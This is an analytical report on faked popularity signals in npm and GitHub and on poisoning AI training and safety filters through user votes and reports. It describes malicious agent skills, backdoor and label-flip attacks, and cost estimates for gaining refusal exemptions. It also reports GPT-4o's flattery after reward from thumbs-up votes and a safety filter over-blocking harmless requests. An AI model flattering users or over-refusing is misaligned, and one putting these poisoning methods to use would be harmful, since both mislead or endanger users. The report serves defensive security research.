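Attackers may not have to download a package themselves to raise its download count, because automated systems fetch new releases and npm counts those fetches as downloads. Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, examined a malicious package called ambar-src. The package's owners uploaded more than 700 versions, hundreds of them harmless, before adding the malicious code. The package passed 50,000 downloads in three days.

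Tenable then published test packages. One, in which only the version number changed between releases, received about 136 downloads per version, according to the Japanese edition of the report, *ダウンロード数の水増し*. At that rate, 700 versions would bring in about 95,000 downloads, so automatic traffic alone could explain the count for ambar-src. Tenable expected a package with an install script, which runs as soon as someone installs the package, to attract more security scanners, but it got only slightly more downloads, about 142 per version. Whatever their share of this traffic, scanners make a malicious package look more popular each time they download it.

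Other attackers have faked much larger download counts. *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* (McCarty, 2025) describes ten malicious packages with inflated counts. One, express-exp, was brand new and had a single version, but npm showed 4.5 million downloads in the previous week. Safety, which published the finding, sells software that detects malicious packages.

The largest known case came to light in September 2026. *Reputation Radar #12* reports that the software company JFrog spent six months tracking two dozen npm packages that posed as mathematics and finance libraries. Together they showed more than 370 million downloads, almost all of them fake. The attackers had set up throwaway GitHub repositories that did nothing but install the packages repeatedly. Reaching the same total by uploading new versions, at 136 downloads each, would have taken about 2.7 million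 versions. GitHub, which owns npm, was hosting both the packages and the repositories that inflated their counts.

Others have confirmed parts of this. The security company Checkmarx examined indexed-btree, which Reput.io places in the same group. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that the package imitated a legitimate one called sorted-btree and collected millions of downloads after its upload on 18 June. Checkmarx linked ten more packages to the operation, including btree-time-index. OSV's *MAL-2026-15877* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, cites separate findings by Amazon and GitHub that btree-time-index contained malicious code. None of these findings independently shows where the downloads came from.

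The faked downloads also make it hard to count the victims. If 99.9% of the 370 million downloads were fake, 370,000 were real, and if 99.99% were fake, 37,000 were real. The only hint of the damage is the roughly €231,000 in cryptocurrency that the attackers may have earned.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Stars are harder to fake than downloads because each account can give a repository only one. Someone who wants 1,000 stars needs 1,000 accounts, or has to pay a seller who controls them. But GitHub accounts are free, so the limit is a weak distinct-source threshold.

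He, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people fake stars. Their software, StarScout, searched public records of activity on GitHub from 2019 to 2024 for two patterns:

- accounts that starred one or a few repositories, did almost nothing else and then fell silent
- groups of accounts that starred the same set of repositories within a short time

Either pattern can have an innocent explanation. A newcomer may open an account, star one project and lose interest, and students on the same course may star the same projects in the same week. The researchers therefore also looked for repositories where suspicious stars arrived in large numbers and made up much of the total.

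StarScout found about six million suspected fake stars, and the researchers identified 18,617 repositories with signs of a fake-star campaign. The activity grew rapidly in 2024, and in July about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars showed such signs. By January 2025, GitHub had deleted about 90% of the flagged repositories but only 57% of the flagged accounts. The deletions suggest that StarScout was mostly right about the repositories. The remaining accounts could still star other repositories, which lowers the attacker's cost per exemption.

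Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that contained malware, often disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Some of the rest went to AI tools and blockchain projects, whose owners presumably wanted attention. He and colleagues compared each repository's fake stars with the real ones it gained in later months, and found that the fake stars attracted a few more real ones for less than two months. After that, repositories with more fake stars tended to gain fewer real ones. This association does not prove that the fake stars drove people away.

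A two-month benefit does little for a company that hopes to build a lasting project, but it is enough for someone distributing malware who expects GitHub to delete the repository soon anyway.

Attackers can also fake the rest of a project's history. Check Point Research's *stargazers ghost network* describes a network of "ghost" accounts that spread malware but also did other things on GitHub, so they looked like normal users. Such accounts would not fit StarScout's first pattern, although the second might still reveal them if they acted together. freeCodeCamp's *protect github repos from malicious clones* describes malicious copies of real projects that outranked the originals in search results. Automated programs kept changing the copies at fixed intervals. This timing makes the copies detectable now, but an attacker could vary it.

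### Malicious repositories that chatbots suggested

In July 2026 the company Island reported on FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. According to Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), more than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data. Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation. That averages about 1,800 per repository, but the npm cases show that download counts are a poor measure of how many people were affected.

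These 800 repositories also appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues of AI tools. Techzine reports that Island could not determine whether someone had submitted the entries or the catalogues had collected them automatically. If the catalogues collected them automatically, the attackers got an apparent endorsement from each catalogue without extra work.

In Island's tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all suggested malicious repositories when asked for AI tools, and sometimes passed on the attackers' installation instructions. Claude Code downloaded one of the repositories to a test machine, but detected suspicious signs and stopped before the malware ran. In other runs it detected the malicious content earlier and did not recommend the repository.

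The tests show that a language model can mistake a malicious project for a legitimate one, but not that popularity was the reason. Island did not compare the same repository with and without its listings or apparent activity, so a model may have relied on the project's description alone.

### AIR's test skill

A month earlier, the security company AIR had tested how far its own skill could spread. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR placed the skill in a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. The skill contained no malicious code but referred agents to a web page that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and Nvidia, rated it safe. AIR then changed the page. It says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and collected only their users' email addresses.

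AIR did not need to buy any stars. The marketplace's repository already had about 36,000, and visitors saw that number when they looked at any skill inside it. Like a publisher's certificate in Windows, the stars lent trust to files that nobody had seen when the trust was earned. To benefit from that trust, AIR only had to get one contribution accepted. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

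Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the public evidence and found the skill's file, the request to add it to the marketplace and the record of its review on GitHub. Hoppe could not confirm the figure of 26,000 users, which comes from AIR alone. AIR also had no comparison group, such as the same skill in an obscure marketplace, so nobody can tell how many of those users came because of the stars and how many because of the advertisement.

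The companies behind the three main reports of 2026 all sell security products, and outsiders have confirmed the existence of the malicious or test files more often than the large numbers:

| Company | What it counted | What outsiders confirmed | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | More than 370 million downloads of two dozen packages | Malicious code in related packages, but not who made the downloads | Tools for storing and scanning packages |
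| Island | About 7,600 malicious repositories with 14 million downloads | No independent count; Techzine relayed Island's findings | A secure web browser for companies |
| AIR | About 26,000 agents reached | The skill's file and its review, but not the number of agents | A "firewall" that vets add-ons for agents |

AIR has the most direct interest in its result. In the announcement *Partnering with Air*, Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, presents the experiments as a way for the company to find a security flaw, prove it, publish it and then sell the fix. Security companies often work this way, but it gives them an incentive to report large numbers.

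### Content that changes after approval

AIR's scanners and reviewers judged a file that was harmless when they read it. The agents later followed instructions on a web page that no scanner or reviewer had approved. An approval covers only what the reviewer examined, so it has little value if the item can load something else afterwards.

Many skills work this way for honest reasons, since a linked manual stays current and a copy doesn't. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Even an honest owner's skill can become unsafe when the links it depends on are abandoned. According to Sequoia Capital, 925 skills depended on links that no longer worked, and AIR gained control over about 134,000 agents by registering the abandoned addresses. An attacker would only have had to pay for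 the addresses to exploit the trust those skills had earned.

Packages have the same weakness whenever a new version appears. The download count covers every version of a package, so a malicious update starts with the popularity of the harmless versions before it. The attackers behind ambar-src set this up themselves, but more often attackers take over a package that is genuinely popular. Raj (2026) reported in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* that malicious versions of keyv and two related packages began stealing passwords and access keys on 4 August 2026. Together, the three packages had more downloads in one week than the total faked for JFrog's two dozen.

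The data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. Some of those downloads were surely automatic, and a download does not prove that malware ran. Even after a large allowance for both, hijacking popular packages has exposed far more users than faking popularity. Popularity is easy to fake, but attackers must still persuade people to adopt a new package, while a hijacked one is already part of their programs.

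### What npm and GitHub have changed

Most of the 2026 countermeasures target hijacked packages. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* lists the measures but gives no figures on how many attacks they have stopped, so readers have to judge their effect from individual cases.

The waiting period has the best evidence behind it. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically, has waited until a new version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. In March 2026, attackers hijacked axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week. Google reports that npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. People and programs usually download axios about 1.8 million times in three hours, though not always the newest version. A three-day wait would have kept Dependabot from proposing any of the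 malicious versions.

The delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. That is reasonably likely to work for a famous package, because many researchers and scanners watch it and they don't have to wait. It is unlikely to work for indexed-btree, which reached npm in June and made the news in September. The delay would not have stopped AIR's skill either, because AIR changed a web page without releasing a new version, so no waiting period would have begun.

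A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and automated process produced a package, so a user can detect a version that came from somewhere else. But if attackers get into the repository or the process, their malware gets a valid record. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found valid provenance on hijacked packages from the software company Red Hat in June 2026. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another malicious release with a valid record. A tool that relaxed its checks for packages with provenance would have relaxed them in both cases.

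GitHub also encourages trusted publishing, in which an automated process releases a package without a permanent password, which attackers often try to steal. But this system can have flaws of its own, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one that affected packages with 10 million downloads.

Two other changes slow down an attacker who has already stolen credentials. If someone changes the email address of an important npm account or uses a recovery code, npm blocks new releases from that account for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to react. Optional staged publishing holds each release until someone approves it with a second form of identification, so a package's past popularity is no longer enough to get a new release published.

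From version 12, npm also blocks install scripts unless the user allows them. Indexed-btree did not need an install script, because its malicious code ran only when a program used the library. The Hacker News describes this method as a likely response to the new rule. But GitHub announced the rule in June 2026, the same month the package appeared, so the attackers may equally have chosen the method to avoid scanners that focus on installation.

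Repeated scanning could catch some changes that a single review misses, if the scanner also follows the skill's links. A scanner that reads only the skill's file will find the same harmless text every time. A stricter approach is to store a hash of everything a skill loads when it is approved and stop the skill if any of it changes. That would have blocked AIR's altered page, but it would also stop a legitimate skill whenever someone corrected a typo in its manual. Evidence that marketplaces rescan effectively is thin. Hoppe found AIR's test skill still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

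Removing a package from npm doesn't remove it from the computers that have it. OSV's entry for btree-time-index advises treating any computer with that package installed as fully compromised. GitHub's list of countermeasures also doesn't include anything that corrects inflated download counts. npm could, for instance, exclude repeated installations by the same repository from its counts, which would have removed much of the total in JFrog's case. The attackers would then have needed more repositories, which are free on GitHub.

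## ChatGPT's thumbs-up training signal and the experiments on poisoned votes

npm shows developers how popular a package is and leaves the decision to them. The maker of a chatbot can go further and train the model on its users' votes, so that everyone gets the behaviour that earlier users approved. The vote may be a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers.

### How a vote changes the model

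OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers requests and software scores the answers with several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

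Votes can enter this process in two ways. The operator can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will vote, and use its predictions as scores. Or it can train the chatbot directly on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the one somebody preferred. A common method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO). Both approaches usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

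chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, a voter has a 50% chance of preferring answer A. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. Training finds the scores that best fit the votes. If 73% of voters prefer an answer to a refusal, the answer ends up about a point ahead, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give it. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version.

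Votes can therefore make a model more likely to answer some kind of dangerous request. Such an exemption is stored in the model's weights and not in a list, so an auditor could detect it from outside only by sending the model dangerous requests on the right subject and checking its responses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, even though nobody had attacked it.

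The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes in the update involved the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself, so the effect of the votes alone cannot be determined from this case.

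The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, the votes will favour a flattering model in both training and testing. This weakness matters even more for poisoning. Gmail's "golden dataset" avoids it because users' votes cannot alter the dataset. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

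Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day and removed the whole update, including any improvements. People noticed the flattery within days because it affected ordinary conversations. A poisoned exemption for one rare kind of dangerous request would probably have lasted much longer.

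### Hearts and refusals at Meta

The GPT-4o case concerned flattery, but there is evidence from Meta that votes also work against refusals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict which messages would receive one. The model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this made little difference. In the end they kept most of the data, including examples they considered adversarial, and relied on a separate safety reward trained on experts' labels.

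The experiment compared three versions of a chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and both safety scores fell somewhat. The third version also said goodbye more often, with "bye" appearing in 2.8% of its answers, compared with 0.72% for the first version, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

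Honest voters were enough to produce these effects, but a few votes also reward harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The user may have been sincere, but a system that learned from this praise would still have reinforced the harmful answer.

An attacker has extra influence because few people vote. According to Han and colleagues, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a user who puts a heart on every message casts about 1,000 times as many votes per message as ordinary users do. An attacker would have needed 1,000 hearts to supply 1% of the 100,000.

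A later Meta system gives users' votes a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators provide the main reward signal, and predicted thumbs-up votes only help to rank candidate answers for training. The researchers had found that training directly on users' votes encouraged the model to exploit quirks in how people vote. For instance, people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

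This arrangement also reduces what an outsider can achieve with false votes, but it makes the annotators a more attractive target. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a malicious annotator who can change only the preference labels as arguably the most realistic attacker. It also presents a method for achieving a given attack's effect on the reward model with fewer changed labels.

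### LLM Hypnosis, an experiment with one dishonest user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one ordinary user could achieve with deliberately false votes. The attacker chooses the prompts and votes but cannot access the training data or write the model's answers, so the votes can only reinforce text the model itself has produced.

The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. A standard run used 2,000 training examples. Of these, 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback, and 200 (10%) imitated the records that the attacker's conversations would leave. They trained the models with KTO, which uses single approvals and disapprovals, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs of responses.

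To find an upper limit, the researchers first let the attacker write training examples directly. The attacker tried to make the model accept facts about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, it chose the false one 97% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. It also repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers to open questions. With votes alone, the two versions of the attack reached 51% and 65% on the two-choice questions, so the effect was between a third and a half smaller than with direct access.

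The other experiments promoted false financial news and an insecure way of writing code:

| What the votes promoted | Two-choice questions, before | Two-choice questions, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | No shift |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No shift |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

General ability hardly changed. In the run with privileged access, the score on a short test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

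The weaker attack's score of 51% on two-choice questions is about what a model would get by guessing, so the attack mostly removed a correct preference without creating a strong false one. Open questions are closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples before the false facts appeared in open answers, and then they appeared in only 16% of them.

Insecure code was different, since 200 poisoned examples were enough to put it into 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than introducing a claim that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, weakening a refusal may be more like adding insecure code than like teaching the model about the invented animal. A model that refuses a dangerous request often has the knowledge to answer it, so the votes would only have to make that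 answer more likely. The experiment did not test this, as none of its three aims was to weaken a refusal.

Training with DPO instead of KTO gave much lower corresponding results, about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper nevertheless describes the effects of the two methods as comparable.

None of these experiments attacked a working service, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. For example, the system that Nie and colleagues describe uses only some of its traffic and removes very similar requests. Removing them is meant to increase variety, but it would probably also discard many of an attacker's repetitive conversations. Many operators also run filters outside the model, which a change in the model's refusal policy does not affect.

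Simple limits on voting would raise the cost, though not by much. If 100 false votes have to reach the training data and the operator accepts at most ten from each account, the attacker needs ten accounts. At $1.24 each, the price worked out earlier for a working fake Facebook account, they would cost about $12. If the operator also trains on only a random 1% of all votes, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, which would cost $1,240.

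### Whether a large crowd dilutes a few bad votes

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments with the false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately to test the common belief that training on users' votes is low-risk because any one person's votes should disappear among millions of others. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

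Their explanation is that the poisoned votes all change the model in the same direction, while most clean votes concern other subjects and don't reverse the change. In a hypothetical set of a million votes, 50 concern one kind of dangerous request, and 35 of those favour refusing while 15 favour answering. An attacker who adds 21 false votes creates a majority of 36 to 35 for answering. The false votes make up 0.002% of the total, but 30% of the votes on that subject.

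The example exaggerates the danger in one respect. Models generalise, so honest votes for refusing similar requests would also count against the attack, as would a separate safety reward like Meta's. But the example does show that the attacker competes only with the people who have voted on the same sort of request, rather than with the whole crowd, as with rare files in Windows.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of false votes that fits this picture. They studied an attacker who reverses existing preference labels, and a simplified type of model trained with DPO. Let G be the strength with which the honest data would pull the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, and let β be the training setting that controls how closely the model stays to its earlier version. To produce exactly that behaviour, the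 attacker needs

reversed labels ≥ G / (2β)

because one reversed label can offset a pull of at most 2β. If G is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 100 labels. Twice as many honest votes against the attacker's aim would roughly double G and the minimum. Honest votes about cooking would barely affect either, provided the attacker leaves the model's answers about cooking alone.

Another theoretical result does not establish that honest data dilutes poisoned data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many invented preference pairs are enough to impose a complete policy of the attacker's choice. This number grows in proportion to the amount of honest data. Yang and colleagues read this as proof that the attacker needs that many pairs, but it is an upper limit on the number needed, so fewer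 might also work. The paper's lower limit for DPO falls as the honest data grows, until it no longer rules anything out. An attacker who wants one exemption also has a much smaller aim than replacing the whole policy.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that, with one existing training method, a single dishonest labeller among many can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller in their example exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody else, so no honest preference counteracts it. They also proved that any method that removes every incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the possible benefit to the k labellers, which is 1% for 100 labellers. Both proofs assume that simple linear formulas describe people's preferences, and neither shows how often such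 cases occur in practice.

### 250 documents in a training set of any size

The strongest evidence against dilution comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a request contains a certain phrase.

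The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. Here the backdoor made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked.

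These results may not carry over to votes. Souly and colleagues did not test preference data. Their attacker writes the poisoned text, whereas a voter can only approve what the model has written, and in *LLM Hypnosis* that difference removed a large part of the attack's effect. A backdoor depends on a phrase that honest users almost never type, so hardly any honest data contradicts it. An exemption that works without a special phrase covers requests that other people make too, and some of those people will vote for a refusal. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model may weaken the effect of votes further.

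How long such backdoors last is also uncertain. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened them, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the safety training that follows in a commercial model. An operator that regularly retrains on new votes might remove an old exemption without noticing, but an attacker with working accounts could vote again.

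### Experiments with poisoned preference data

It is still hard to predict from studies of preference data what would happen with a hundred times as many honest votes. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning in the later stages of training often reported the share of poisoned data without the absolute number, and did not vary the mixture of poisoned and clean data.

Poisoning a small share of the preference data can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which poisoning 0.5% of the data created a harmful backdoor through DPO and another in which researchers manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. But larger shares sometimes have less effect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs produced the attacker's behaviour in 30% of tests on one model and 7% on another.

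Differences in training probably explain some of this variation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned preferences worked on their own with DPO, but with a method that uses a separate reward model, they worked only if someone had also poisoned an earlier training stage. An operator that tests only its votes for poisoning could therefore underestimate the danger.

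In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence that limits the influence of the most powerful votes. They calculate how much reversing each preference pair's label would change the training, then remove the pairs with the greatest potential effect or give them less weight. The operator doesn't have to know which labels are false, but needs an upper estimate of how many there are.

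The method can weaken safety training. A pair has a large potential effect when its two answers differ greatly in the features that the model uses, as a refusal and a full answer to the same dangerous request probably do. An operator that removed such pairs to stop an attacker could also lose many of the honest votes that taught the model to refuse.

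## Safety filters for language models that keep learning after release

Many companies that offer a chatbot also run a separate safety filter, usually a smaller language model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter also keeps learning after release, often faster than the chatbot because retraining it takes much less computing power. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the Chinese security company Sangfor that needs about six hours of training for most updates.

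### Why companies keep changing their filters

A filter that isn't updated after release falls behind as new attacks appear. In March 2026, Sangfor's filter had an F1 score of 22 out of 100 on false claims about territorial sovereignty, a subject missing from its training data. F1 drops when a filter misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. After an update aimed at this subject, the filter scored 99. Before Sangfor automated most of the work, each such update took its staff 40 to 90 hours, and they completed three or four a month.

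False positives are the other reason to retrain a filter. Sangfor's filter caught 97% of harmful requests written as role-play, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut the false positive rate to below 2% without lowering the detection rate.

SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes complaints from developers and researchers whose harmless requests the filter blocked. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so its filter blocks more requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin gives more people a good reason to ask for an exemption and makes it harder to identify the people whose reasons are bad.

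### Membrane's paired entries

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can learn without retraining. The filter keeps a memory of up to 200 written entries, and a language model reads the relevant ones before it decides whether to block a request. Each entry pairs conditions for blocking a harmful request with conditions for permitting a harmless one that looks similar. The second set of conditions is a learned exemption, written in plain text that a person can read and delete.

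One of the paper's examples pairs two requests about the novel *A Game of Thrones*. The harmful request asks for a long passage from the copyrighted book, and the harmless one asks for an analysis of the political intrigue in a key scene. Both mention the same author, characters and plot, so a filter that had stored only the harmful request might also refuse the harmless one. Membrane's entry covers attempts to obtain the protected text and exempts analysis and criticism that do not reproduce it.

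The system writes an entry as follows:

1. It takes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart, and records whether the filter let the harmful one through, blocked the harmless one or judged both correctly.
2. A language model called the planner compares the pair with existing entries and decides whether to create, update or delete an entry, or to leave the memory alone.
3. A language model called the writer drafts both halves of the entry.
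4. Ordinary program code checks the draft. It rejects an entry that lacks a required part, nearly duplicates another or would exceed the memory's capacity.
5. The entry takes effect immediately, without a trial period.

The checks in step 4 mostly concern the entry's form. Ordinary code cannot judge whether a request described as harmless really is.

When a new request arrives, a search picks out 15 entries with similar content. A component called the critic discards those that don't apply. The filter then reads the request along with the remaining entries, which guide its decision but don't dictate it.

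The pairing reduces false positives. In tests on a chatbot, the filter refused 3.5% of harmless requests with the pairing and 15.3% without it. Choi and colleagues also tested two outside collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. Adding the memory cut refusals from 16% to 9% on one and from 57% to 34% on the other, while the filter still blocked about 90% of plainly harmful requests.

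### Poisoning Membrane's memory

Choi and colleagues then poisoned the memory in two ways. In one test, the attacker controlled the feedback, so every false lesson had to pass through the planner, the writer and the checks. In the other, the attacker wrote false entries straight into the memory, which requires access to the operator's storage. The poison presented either harmful requests as safe, to gain exemptions, or harmless requests as dangerous, to cause refusals. The table shows the results with 20% poison.

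| Method of poisoning | Successful attacks, when the poison aimed at exemptions | Harmless requests refused, when it aimed at refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| False feedback | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Direct writing | 2.1% | 32.1% |
| Direct writing, with less weight for unvetted entries | 2.1% | 10.8% |

The attempts to poison exemptions had almost no effect. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 requests, which would make the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% one extra success. Causing refusals was much easier, especially with direct writing.

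Several safeguards limited the effect of the poisoned feedback. The search returned the resulting false exemptions only 5.6% of the time, and the critic removed 40% of those. The filter's own judgement probably mattered most, because writing entries directly gained no exemptions even though it bypassed the planner, the writer and the checks. In F5's firewall, by contrast, an exemption turns the check off.

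Reducing the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth kept all directly written false entries out of the search results. This defense doesn't help against false feedback, because entries from the normal learning process carry full weight.

The results are encouraging, but the harmful requests in these tests were probably easier to recognise than those in the main tests. Without poison, the filter missed only 2.1% of them, compared with an average of 9.1% in the main tests. The figures are also averages over many subjects, so poisoning could have created an exemption for one subject without noticeably changing them.

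No one tested a patient attacker with many accounts, either. Choi and colleagues argue that lasting corruption would take many coherent, fabricated interactions that each pass the checks. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how many, and language models are good at producing coherent text in bulk. Choi and colleagues also exclude an attacker who knows the filter's instructions and designs the permitting half of an entry to exploit them.

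The version of Membrane for AI agents may be more exposed to poisoning than the chatbot version. Some of its entries describe conditions under which an action is safe, and the filter is instructed to permit a request that clearly matches one, even if other features look suspicious. The poisoning tests covered only the chatbot version.

In trials that imitated live use, Membrane learned from the verdicts of a separate language model that reviewed each interaction, not from a crowd. The filter's F1 score clearly improved on 11 of 12 streams of unfamiliar attacks, but refusals of harmless requests also rose on 11 of the 12, in one case from 5% to 17%. To poison such a system, an attacker has to deceive the reviewing model, and extra accounts help only by giving the attacker more chances to do so.

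### A filter that learns from users' reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, came closer to learning exemptions from users. Its filter also consults a written memory, but it learns from users who report its mistakes. A language model turns these reports into general rules. One rule allows people to share public information, even if they have confidential jobs.

A general rule has to earn the system's confidence before the filter can use it. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, the confidence is

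the 5% point of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution

A rule's confidence is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. If the reports are independent evidence, there is a 5% chance, given those reports, that the true figure is lower. When no report contradicts the rule, the confidence is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting reports. One report gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The default threshold is 0.55, so the fifth report brings the rule into use. With one contradiction the rule needs about seven supporting reports, and with three it needs about 11.

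The method works well despite honest mistakes in the reports. In simulations on three benchmarks, the filter's average F1 score rose from 82 without learning to 96 with accurate reports. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reports at random, the score was still 92, compared with 85 without the confidence threshold.

Random errors rarely agree, however. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong, five reports are all wrong about once in 3,000 times. Someone who controls five accounts can make all five reports wrong every time. The accounts would cost $6.20, at the $1.24 worked out earlier for a working fake Facebook account. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, but did not test this.

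Some details of the design could make an attack cheaper still:

- The system counts reports and not the users behind them, so unless the operator adds a limit, one account could supply all five.
- It processes each day's reports as one group and credits a new rule with every report in the group that has the same verdict. Honest complaints about other wrong blocks could therefore count in favour of an attacker's rule.
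- Where similar cases have received opposite verdicts, it also writes narrower rules, and these skip the confidence threshold. One false report beside one honest one may be enough to create such a rule, although the filter sees the evidence on both sides and makes the final decision.

Confidence in a false exemption is also unlikely to fall later, because people whose dangerous requests it allows won't report the mistake.

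An operator can set a higher threshold for rules that permit than for rules that refuse. At a threshold of 0.9, a permitting rule would need 28 uncontradicted reports, which raises the price of the accounts an attacker needs to about $35. That is still very little, and an honest user with an unusual job might never find 27 others to report the same problem. Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option but do not show that they work as intended.

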